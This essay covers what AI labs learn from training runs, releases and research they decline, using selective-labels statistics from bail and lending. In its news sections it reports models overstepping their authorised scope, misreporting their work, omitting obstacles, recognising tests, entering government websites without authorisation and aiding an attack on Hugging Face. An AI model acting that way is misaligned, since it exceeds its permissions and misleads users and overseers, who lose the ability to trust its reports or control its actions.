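# Learning from the training runs, model releases and research directions AI labs decide against

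## What AI labs decide against and what becomes known afterwards

AI labs consider many more projects than they carry out. They drop planned training runs, keep finished models off the market, and leave lines of research alone after a brief look. A *declined option* is a training run, model release or research direction that a lab considered and decided against, for whatever reason. A lab eventually learns how the projects it carries out turn out, but declining an option usually leaves a *missing outcome*, a result that nobody observed because the option never went ahead. Statisticians speak of "selective labels" when outcomes exist only for the cases a decision-maker accepted. Labs therefore rely mostly on experience with the options they accepted when they decide how strict the next safety test should be and which designs deserve another try.

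### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) broke the news in the Wall Street Journal story *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, and reported that OpenAI had been aiming for an October debut in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, wrote that the company might have announced the model at its developer conference on September 29. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been out for less than four weeks.

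The new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse than its predecessor in two areas. It did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also acted beyond what users had authorised, an area OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would push ahead without asking permission, and at times it turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

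The model's improvement and its overreach may have the same cause. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes a statement in which Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, a capability that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more long tasks, but it will probably also keep going more often when it should have stopped to ask. If so, OpenAI could not easily have removed the fault without losing some of what made the model worth releasing. Jain said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

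News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, while Zeff called it a scrapped release. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) said OpenAI would not release the model, but Gangwar thought a later launch remained possible. Descriptions of the model's faults also became more severe as the story was retold. Zeff, who had interviewed Jain, wrote that the model was not always honest with users about its actions. Gangwar wrote in a summary a day later that it had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

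The next Astra model came out in mid-November. Labs publish a safety document called a system card with each major model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card's seven opening findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Those that compare the new models with an older one use GPT-6 Astra, and none of the seven mentions GPT-6.1.

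One of the seven is directly relevant to the September decision. On most alignment evaluations, which test how well a model's behaviour matches what people want, both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Similar misreporting had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The regression may have been smaller or less harmful in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have changed its standard in seven weeks. Outsiders can't tell which from a comparison with GPT-6 Astra alone, though scores for GPT-6.1 on the same tests would help. Even those scores would need some caution, because OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

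The public knows that two test results got worse and that OpenAI considered this serious enough to give up a launch. To judge whether OpenAI was right, an outsider would need to know how large the regressions were, where the threshold lay and how often such failures cause damage in ordinary use. Several academics commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision. He pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by scope and authorisation, and he wanted independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's in London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it odd that anyone would debate withholding it, but he added that the information released so far does not show how likely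 the model was to cause harm.

Baronchelli's comparison makes a good case for caution. However, carmakers have decades of accident records to help them estimate what a given rate of brake failure does on the road, while the record for software agents that exceed their instructions is short. Baronchelli also noted that tests of individual agents cannot always predict how agents will behave when many of them interact, because the size of the group can change the result. Even if OpenAI published all its test scores, part of the question would therefore remain open.

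If GPT-6.1 Astra, once released, would have done nothing worse than irritate some users, the cancellation was a *false alarm*, an option declined as too dangerous that would have done no serious harm. If it would have deleted a company's records and reported the job as complete, the cancellation produced an *averted harm*, damage that did not happen because the lab declined. The announcement and the two regressions would look the same to an outsider in either case.

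Much more is known about GPT-6 Astra, the released predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran it on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in a deployment simulation, a method for estimating before deployment how a model would behave in use. It drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception in coding and on how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. After the launch, OpenAI ran automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers had the model use tools. Comparing the monitoring results with test scores can show how the scores relate to behaviour in use. No such comparison exists for GPT-6.1 Astra because it never reached those customers.

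### The stages of building a model

A large model goes through roughly five stages, and a lab can turn back at any of them.

1. Small-scale tests come first. Researchers train cheap, short-lived models to predict which design, mix of data or training recipe will do best at full size. A lab can compare a great many candidates this way and will carry only a few of them further, so this is where it declines the largest number of options.

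2. In pretraining, a full-size model learns to predict text from an enormous body of it. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips and yields a *base model*, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to behave. A lab may cancel such a run before it starts, or stop it partway if the results disappoint or another project needs the chips more.

3. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. One base model can give rise to many versions at this stage, so a lab that drops a version may still keep the base and train another from it.

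4. In *internal deployment*, the lab's own staff use the model, without public release. They may have it write code, run experiments or produce training data for other models.

5. Last comes the *release decision*: the choice, made after testing, to release a model, restrict it, keep it internal or drop it.

The stages overlap. Staff may use an early version while training continues, and safety testing happens at several points. A safety concern can also affect the earlier stages, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows. The company paused a large reinforcement learning run and restarted it on August 28, 2026 with new safety and security requirements. OpenAI said at the time that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. For Astra and similar models, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it.

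Research directions do not fit neatly into this sequence. A lab may decide against a new architecture, a different way of grading or a method of oversight before anyone has trained anything. Often there is no decision with a clear date. A team gets no computing time, its members move to other work and the idea lapses.

The later a lab rejects a project, the more evidence it has about it. When an idea fails a small-scale test, the lab has a few measurements on a small model. By the time a model is finished, the lab has a full set of test results and perhaps months of use by staff. But labs reject hundreds of small ideas and only occasionally a finished model, so they have little evidence about most of the options they reject.

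### Ways of declining and reasons for it

Most outlets described GPT-6.1 Astra as a case of outright refusal. Labs can also take milder steps, which leave different things unknown.

A lab can also delay a release. On August 7, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's internal safety policy, "critical" describes a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, but still intended to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model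 specifically because of hacking concerns. OpenAI released the model on September 3. Most outcomes of a release still become known after a delay like this, but not what the model would have done in August with the weaker safeguards it had then. Because the model had stronger protections when it was released, its record since September cannot show whether the delay was necessary.

A lab can also release a model to a limited group of users. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers and developers to follow within days, and kept the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Better-known limited releases include OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A limited release provides evidence from real use,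 but from an unusual group of users. A lab picks trusted testers because it expects them not to misuse the model, so a few months without misuse among them are weak evidence about what criminals would do with it.

A lab can also keep a model for its own use or shut it down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model, which it has not publicly named, after the model played a key role in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Once a model is deactivated, even the lab's own staff can no longer learn about it by using it.

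Labs probably drop most of their cancelled models for reasons unrelated to danger. A model may score no better than the last one, or cost more to run than customers would pay. Its chips may be needed for a more promising project. Safety and commerce can also bear on the same decision. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The day after the cancellation, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) covered a related model from OpenAI's cheaper line. A company that can sell a cheap model of similar ability gives up less by holding one back than a company with nothing else to offer, so its decision is weaker evidence of how dangerous it believed the model to be.

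OpenAI confirmed its decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies faced pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without authorisation. None of this makes the stated reason false, but a lab has more to gain from announcing a refusal on safety grounds than from announcing that an expensive model turned out mediocre. The decisions that outsiders hear about therefore probably make safety look like a more common reason for declining an option than it is.

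### What a model shows without being released

A lab may use a model internally even if it doesn't release it. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in a risk report that it had an internal "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its top model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no current plans to release Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic found Model 2 noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

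Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of these. If so, Anthropic may never have had to decide whether a finished model was safe enough to release. Anyone counting unreleased models as evidence of caution would have to leave Model 2 out, or at least list it separately.

Anthropic nonetheless learns a lot from Model 2. It can see whether the code works, how often the model oversteps its instructions and whether staff come to rely on it. But this evidence comes from its own employees working on its own systems. They are skilled, and few of them will try to use the model for fraud or break its safeguards. An internal trial can show that a model misbehaves when nobody is trying to make it, but it reveals much less about deliberate misuse by outsiders or rare failures that appear only across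 millions of conversations.

Formal tests do not fill that gap well, because the models are becoming too capable for them to measure. In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered increases in capability. When tests can't measure these increases, more of the evidence comes from day-to-day use, which outsiders cannot see.

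On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that employees at two labs doubted whether some unreleased models could be released safely. Their doubts deserve more weight than an outsider's guess because they may have worked with the models. But these doubts are still forecasts, based at most on evidence from inside the labs, since the models have not been released.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that keeping a model in-house does not contain all of its effects. During OpenAI's own testing, an unreleased model that the company later deactivated helped damage another company, which is one of the outcomes that withholding a model is supposed to prevent. The attack also provided evidence about harm that no lab would have chosen to collect in that way.

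The table below lists what remains after a lab declines each kind of option. It assumes the lab kept its files, which is most doubtful for research directions.

| Declined option | When the lab usually decides | Evidence left behind | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | After small-scale tests, or partway through pretraining or reinforcement learning | Small-scale results, the forecast for full size, cost estimates, measurements up to the point where the run stopped | How good the full-size model would have been; abilities and faults that appear only at full size |
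| Release | After safety testing, often after some internal deployment | Test scores, logs and incidents from staff use, sometimes a public statement, the model itself if the lab keeps it | Behaviour among millions of users, misuse by outsiders, how well the safeguards would have held, the good the model would have done |
| Research direction | Before any large experiment, often with no formal decision | Proposals, pilot results, the memories of those involved, sometimes related work published elsewhere | Whether the idea would have worked with sustained effort, and what later work it would have made possible |

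## Missing outcomes and what they leave undetermined

A judge deciding on bail either releases a defendant or jails them until trial, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to compare computer predictions of such failures with the judges' assessments. Court records were a poor test because they contained outcomes only for the defendants judges had released, who were not a random sample.

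The decision, D, is 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the defendant would miss the court date after being released and 0 if the defendant would appear. Every defendant has a value of Y, including those in jail, but the court learns it only when D = 1. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) treats the entry in the file as the product D × Y. This product is 0 both for released defendants who came to court and for all defendants who stayed in jail. Anyone who adds up the entries without looking at D will count every jailed defendant as someone who would have appeared.

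Each part has a counterpart in a release decision.

| Part | Bail | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A defendant awaiting trial | A finished model |
| D = 1 | The judge releases the defendant | The lab releases the model |
| D = 0 | The judge keeps the defendant in jail | The lab withholds the model |
| Y = 1 | The defendant would miss the court date if released | The model would cause a serious incident if released |
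| Recorded features, X | Current charge, earlier convictions | Test scores, size, planned safeguards |
| Unrecorded information, U | Whatever the judge noticed and left out of the file | Staff impressions, informal warnings |

The outcome Y has a definite value only if "release" means one specific action. For example, the delayed GPT-6 Astra had one Y for a release in August and another for its actual release in September. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) therefore defines Y under a single specified action that is the same for every case.

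A lab planning its next release wants to know how often models with certain test scores would cause a serious incident, P(Y = 1 | X). Its records give the frequency among models with those scores that it also considered fit for release, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that an algorithm trained on such records estimates only the second probability.

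### Related problems

Survivorship bias arises when cases drop out of view because of what happened to them. A study of only the companies still in business, for example, misses the ones that went bankrupt. Those bankruptcies happened, so a researcher can look them up, but a withheld model has no public history to find.

Publication bias concerns results that exist, such as a study that a researcher ran but never published. A lab that has withheld a cancelled model's test scores could fix that problem by publishing them, but the scores would not show how the model would have behaved among millions of users.

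Every decision leaves some outcomes unobserved. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that nobody can observe what treatment A would have done for a person who received treatment B. This is a minor problem in an ideal randomised trial, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. But a judge or a safety team decides by trying to predict the outcome, so the cases with missing outcomes would probably have turned out differently, on average, from the others.

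### Forty candidate models

Suppose a lab has finished 40 models. It released 30 of them, and 3 of those caused a serious incident. It withheld the other 10. The share of all 40 that would have caused a serious incident, had the lab released every one, is a weighted average:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(Y = 1 | D = 0) × P(D = 0)

The first product, for the released models, is 10% × 75%, or 7.5%. The second is 25% times the incident rate that the withheld models would have had, which is unknown. That rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the total lies between 7.5% and 32.5%. Dominitz and Manski give the general rule that, for any outcome between 0 and 1, the range for the average is exactly as wide as the share of cases with missing outcomes, here 25 percentage points. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) extends this to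 outcomes on a longer scale. If the lab graded the harm from each model from 1 to 5, the range for the average grade would be one point wide.

People who want a single figure usually pick one of three, each based on a guess about the ten withheld models. Dividing 3 incidents by all 40 models gives 7.5% and treats the withheld models as harmless. Dividing by the 30 released models gives 10% and treats the withheld ones as equally risky. Counting all ten as dangerous gives 13 out of 40, or 32.5%.

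The number of false alarms, meaning withheld models that would not have caused an incident, could be anywhere from 0 to 10, which is the whole possible range. It is far less certain than the overall incident rate because the 30 released models supply three quarters of the outcomes needed to calculate that rate, but do not establish whether the lab was right to withhold the other ten.

A longer record would not narrow the range. If the lab built 400 models and released the same proportion of them, the range would still run from 7.5% to 32.5%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets. Election polls are an extreme case. Dominitz and Manski cite polling from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents preferred Donald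 Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

Few would take that range as a forecast or accept that the lab's ten withheld models might all have been harmless. It seems reasonable to assume that withheld models are on average at least as risky as released ones. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses the same idea for bail: if a quota made judges release more people, the additional people should be riskier on average than those already released, unless the judges' estimates are badly wrong. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting rare violence, likewise treats released defendants as the safer group, so the true rate of violence among all defendants may be higher than the observed rate. For the lab, the assumption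 means that at least 1 of the 10 withheld models would have caused an incident, which raises the lower bound to 4 in 40, or 10%. The upper bound stays at 32.5%, and as many as 9 of the withheld models could still have been false alarms.

The assumption that withheld models are more dangerous than released ones holds only if the lab withheld models because they were dangerous and could tell which ones were. A lab that drops models mainly because they are mediocre may be withholding its safest ones, since a model that is bad at using a computer can't do much damage with it. Even a lab that decides purely on safety can get the order wrong. It may release a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, and withhold a less dangerous one that misbehaves openly. The assumption is most credible for models that a lab withheld on stated safety grounds, after tests with a good record of predicting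 incidents.

### Two labs with the same record

Suppose two labs, North and South, have each finished 40 models, released 30, had 3 serious incidents and withheld 10 models for what they describe as safety reasons. All 10 of North's withheld models would have caused a serious incident if released, but none of South's would have. North has therefore prevented 10 serious incidents, while South has given up 10 useful models without preventing any.

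The two labs have identical public records, so no calculation from those records can tell them apart. A regulator who wanted to hold up the better lab as an example would have to guess which one it was. The labs' own staff may not know either, because both groups have seen ten worrying models and no consequences, and each could sincerely believe that they work at North.

In a similar example from Mansouri, the missing outcomes determine which of two predictors is better. Outcomes are known for a quarter of the cases, and half of those outcomes are bad. The first predictor always forecasts a good outcome and the second always forecasts a bad one, so each is wrong in half the observed cases. Mansouri scores each predictor by its average error on the half of all cases where it does worst, from 0 if it makes no errors to 1 if it gets every case in that half wrong. If every hidden outcome is good,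 the first predictor scores 0.25 and the second scores 1. If every hidden outcome is bad, the scores swap. A lab choosing between two safety tests can face the same difficulty, because which test is better may depend on the outcomes for models it never released.

Real labs have more information than counts, such as test scores. If North's ten models had failed their tests badly and South's had narrowly missed a threshold, most people would guess correctly which lab was which. But their guess would rely on a link between test scores and incidents, which the labs can have learned only from models they released.

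### Why recorded features do not fill the gap

A natural correction is to assign a withheld model the incident rate of released models with the same scores. *Man and machine* (2026), on AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of a sentencing tool in Virginia in which Stevenson and Doleac assigned detainees the reoffending rate of released people with the same risk score. The method works if, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision was unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call such data "missing at random".

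But judges and safety teams also act on information that is never recorded. Suppose eight of the lab's models had the same borderline score. The lab released four, and one of those caused an incident, so the correction assigns a 25% risk to each of the four it withheld and predicts one more incident among them. All four might have caused harm if staff withheld them after watching them ignore instructions, but perhaps none would have if the lab withheld them because it had no chips left to run them. When a lab treats two models with equal scores differently, this suggests that someone knew something the score leaves out. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls such unrecorded inputs "intangibles" and notes that they prevent an unbiased reconstruction of the missing outcomes.

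Recording more background variables does not necessarily solve this problem. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that researchers can be more confident in this kind of correction as they record more of them. Dominitz and Manski disagree. They argue that this belief may be well founded in a particular setting but has no general basis, and that an additional variable can even make the assumption false where it had been true. A lab that writes down its staff's worries usefully moves some information from U to X, but it still cannot check from the outcomes it has whether anything important remains unrecorded.

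The correction also fails when some kinds of case never go ahead, even if the file is complete. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. There are no released defendants to compare them with, so any estimate for this group is an extrapolation. Similarly, a lab that blocks every model above a certain level of hacking ability will have no released model above that level for comparison.

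De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much this matters with records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In a partly artificial version of the data, they kept the real decision only for calls that staff were almost certain to investigate, and labelled all the others as dismissed and harmless. A model trained on the investigated calls did not generalize to calls that staff had confidently and correctly dismissed. Testing the model only on investigated calls would not have revealed this failure.

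Their remedy was to treat the experts' prediction as the outcome wherever the experts almost always agree. That is sensible where the experts have proved reliable. For AI labs, it would mean recording every unanimously blocked model as dangerous, which would rule out false alarms by definition in cases nobody has checked.

Counting missing outcomes as failures has produced misleading prediction models in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients who had suffered cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, in many cases because doctors had withdrawn life support. Earlier researchers had often counted such patients as failures to recover, so their models largely learned to predict when doctors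 stop treatment and learned much less about which patients could have recovered. Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from an earlier clinical study, in which three to five experts per patient had judged the chance of recovery, and kept these estimates separate from observed outcomes. Prediction models that ranked the patients with observed outcomes about equally well could still give very different probabilities for the others. A lab could collect expert estimates for withheld models in the same way, as long as it recorded them as opinions and not as observed outcomes.

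### What researchers can still establish

Many possible assumptions are stronger than assuming nothing but weaker than assuming that the data are missing at random. Rambachan and colleagues let the analyst set a limit on how far the cases without outcomes may differ from those with outcomes, and then calculate every answer consistent with that limit. Mansouri sets the limit on odds. If released models have an incident rate of 10%, their odds are 1 to 9. A limit of 2 allows the odds for withheld models to be up to twice as high or half as high, which corresponds to incident rates between 5.3% and 18.2%. The table applies this method to the 40 models, and the rows that use odds show expected numbers of false alarms.

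| Assumption about the ten withheld models | Incident rate if the lab had released all 40 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% to 32.5% | 0 to 10 |
| On average at least as risky as released models | 10% to 32.5% | 0 to 9 |
| Odds within a factor of 5 of released models | 8.0% to 16.4% | 6.4 to 9.8 |
| Odds within a factor of 2 of released models | 8.8% to 12.0% | 8.2 to 9.5 |
| Exactly as risky as released models | 10% | 9 |

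The ranges are narrow only because of the assumption. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger. A factor of 2 would be a strange choice for a lab with a competent safety team, because the models it withheld should be much more dangerous than the ones it released.

The calculation can also start from a claim and work out what missing outcomes would make it false. Suppose the lab says that fewer than 15% of its 40 models would have caused a serious incident. That is false if three or more of the withheld models would have caused one, an incident rate of at least 30%, which is three times the rate among released models. Readers can then judge whether so large a difference is plausible. Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loan applications at an Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more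 accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how much the cases without outcomes would have to differ from those with outcomes for that gap to disappear.

Some comparisons need no assumption about how much the groups differ. D'Amour once advised a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the software would have refused someone the loan officers had approved, the company could check whether that person repaid. It had no repayment records for people the officers had refused, so it couldn't check the cases where the software was more lenient. Similarly, a lab can work out which incidents a stricter standard would have prevented and which harmless releases it would have blocked, but it can't tell from its records what would have happened under a looser one. The lab will therefore see evidence that a standard was too lax without looking for it, but has to get evidence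 that it was too strict from outside its records.

Even so, a lab can sometimes show that a partly more lenient rule is better. Suppose a new test would have stopped the three models that caused incidents, changed nothing about the other 27 releases and cleared two of the ten withheld models. Only those two models' unknown outcomes affect the comparison. Even if both had caused incidents, the new test would have let through two dangerous models instead of three, so it does better in every case. If it had cleared four, the result would depend on how many of them would have caused incidents. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops this reasoning for algorithms that must be both accurate and fair. It fills in every missing outcome in the way most favourable to the existing rule, and if an alternative still does better,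 it does better under every other possibility too. A lab using this argument would have to design the test without knowing which models had caused incidents, because otherwise catching those three would prove very little.

A randomised trial can reveal more, as D'Amour explains using a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues on comparing two decision processes when cases are assigned to them at random. Suppose two review panels are each randomly assigned 40 models. One withholds 10 and lets through 3 that cause incidents, while the other withholds 16 and lets through 1. Both should have received about the same number of dangerous models, so the stricter panel must have stopped two more of them. It withheld six more models in all, so it also raised four more false alarms. We can work out this difference without knowing how many false alarms either panel raised. With only 40 models per panel,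 however, chance variation could easily be larger than the difference.

When missing outcomes can be recovered, choosing carefully which to recover can remove more of the uncertainty. Mansouri took loans with known repayment outcomes, hid some of the results and then revealed first those that would reduce the uncertainty most for their cost. Recovering about 16% of the hidden results removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% when the results were chosen at random. But those borrowers had already repaid or defaulted, whereas the outcome of releasing a withheld model has not happened. A lab would therefore need a *substitute outcome*, which is evidence from another source, such as a simulation or another lab's release. Mansouri's result is still a reason to investigate first the withheld models about which opinions differ most and a mistake would be most serious.

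### Where the comparison with bail is weak

Courts decide about very large numbers of defendants under similar rules. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools. A lab, by contrast, might make a few dozen major release decisions in several years. If 3 of the 30 released models had incidents, and the 30 were a random sample from some larger group, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true incident rate would run from about 2% to 27%. That range does not include the further uncertainty about the withheld models.

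The models are not a random sample from any larger population. A chatbot from 2023 has little in common with an agent from 2026 that runs for days on other people's computers, so an average over the two describes neither. Dividing the models into comparable groups soon leaves only one in each group. The bounds remain valid for a fixed set of 40 past models, but they are a weak guide to the next model.

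Rival labs also complicate the standard analysis, which assumes what D'Amour calls "no interference": the outcome of a case depends only on the decision about that case. This is roughly right for most defendants but often wrong for AI models. If a competitor has already released a model that is just as good at hacking, criminals gain little from another. If no competitor has, the same release could do great damage, or could give defenders the tool they need to fix their systems first. Y for the withheld model therefore depends on whether the competitor releases, and a release may itself prompt the competitor to hurry.

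Withholding a model also differs from jailing a defendant, who is certain not to miss a court date while in jail. A withheld model can still cause harm in internal deployment, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so a lab that records zero harm for every withheld model will overstate what it gained by withholding them.

Finally, a court knows the same day whether a defendant has appeared, but an incident involving an AI model may take months to be discovered, and investigators may disagree about whether the model caused it. Some of the 27 released models that seemed harmless may have caused serious damage that nobody has traced to them. If so, even the widest range for the 40 models is too narrow, and the true incident rate could be above 32.5%.

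## How learners come to misjudge options they stopped trying

People who get a bad result from an option usually try something else. If the result was bad luck, they will probably go on underrating the option, because only further trials would show their mistake. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that burns itself on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

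Luck can also make an option look better than it is, but that mistake tends to correct itself because the learner tries the option again, sees more ordinary results and thinks less of it. Unlucky options can keep their poor reputation even if learners are not timid and reason well. Denrell and March offered this as another explanation for caution and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to character or culture.

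### One bad trial

Suppose an option's true value is 0, and each trial returns that value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option once, drops it if the result is negative, and otherwise keeps trying it until the true value is clear.

Half of all learners get a negative first result, averaging about -0.80, and they keep believing it because they collect no more results. The other half start with an average of +0.80 and end at 0 as they collect more. The average belief across all learners is therefore about -0.40, even though the first results averaged 0 and nobody misread them.

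Here the mistake does no harm, because the option is no better than doing nothing. If its true value were 0.5, 31% of learners would see a negative first result and give up an option that would have gained them an average of 0.5 on every later trial. If its true value were -0.5, 31% would see a positive first result and continue, but they would soon discover their error.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, derives a formula for the size of the bias. For learners who average their first k trials, stop for good if that average is c or lower, and otherwise learn the truth, it reduces to

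average belief = −[σ / √(2πk)] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The table applies it to an option worth 0.

| Rule for dropping the option | Noise (σ) | Learners who drop it | Their average belief | Average belief of all learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, below 0 | 1 | 50% | -0.80 | -0.40 |
| Average of four trials, below 0 | 1 | 50% | -0.40 | -0.20 |
| One trial, below -1 | 1 | 16% | -1.53 | -0.24 |
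| One trial, below 0 | 3 | 50% | -2.39 | -1.20 |

Waiting for four trials halves the bias. Tolerating mildly bad results also reduces it overall, although the few learners who still give up think worse of the option than those who gave up under the stricter rule. The last row shows why Denrell and March expected learning to bias learners against risky options. When two options are worth the same on average, the one with more variable results ends up with the worse reputation. They expected the same for novel options, which may look worse at first than they are.

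Learners can come to underrate an option even if they only cut back on it. Denrell gives the example of a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after a bad experience. In his numerical version, a learner makes two trials, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 after the ten extra trials, while a first average of -1 shrinks only to -0.67 after the one. The final estimate is 0.14 too low on average, and 59% of learners underrate the option. A lab that keeps one researcher on a disappointing idea and assigns ten to a promising one can expect the same kind of bias.

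In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved a similar result for a broad class of data collection methods. If a clinical trial assigns more patients to treatments that do well early, the observed averages understate the effect of every treatment, including the successful ones. The paper's statistical correction reduced this bias in experiments.

The bias changes direction if people collect more data after a bad result. A safety team that accepts every reassuring test score but repeats every alarming test will correct only the scores that chance made worse, so on average it will think its models are safer than they are.

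Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Denrell cites Dittmar and Duchin's finding that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect, but the executives may also have learned a correct lesson about debt.

### Confidence built on accepted cases

Someone who chooses among many candidates can also misjudge their own skill at choosing. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) asked how an employer could assess the performance of rejected job applicants. The employer sees only how its hires turned out, and their success can look like proof of good judgement.

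Suppose a manager picks 20 people from 100 applicants, 80 of whom could do the job. If the manager chooses no better than chance, about 16 of the 20 will still succeed, which looks like a good record even though about 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would have succeeded too. If the firm then trains its new staff so well that 18 succeed, the record will look even better, although the selection contributed nothing.

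In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process that combined the validity of people's judgement with the share of suitable candidates, the share accepted and the effect of acceptance itself. They found that people could become and stay overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. But if only 10 of the 100 applicants could do the job, a manager choosing at random would see about 2 successes in 20 and would soon doubt the method. False confidence grows most easily where most candidates are good anyway, so almost any safety test would seem to work for a lab whose models were nearly all harmless.

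Einhorn and Hogarth's example of a waiter shows why people often leave such beliefs untested. The waiter thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and he gives them better service. They do tip well, but perhaps because of the service. To find out, he would have to give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If his judgement is good, this will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people who understood the dilemma would necessarily choose to learn.

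### Outsiders who mostly see survivors

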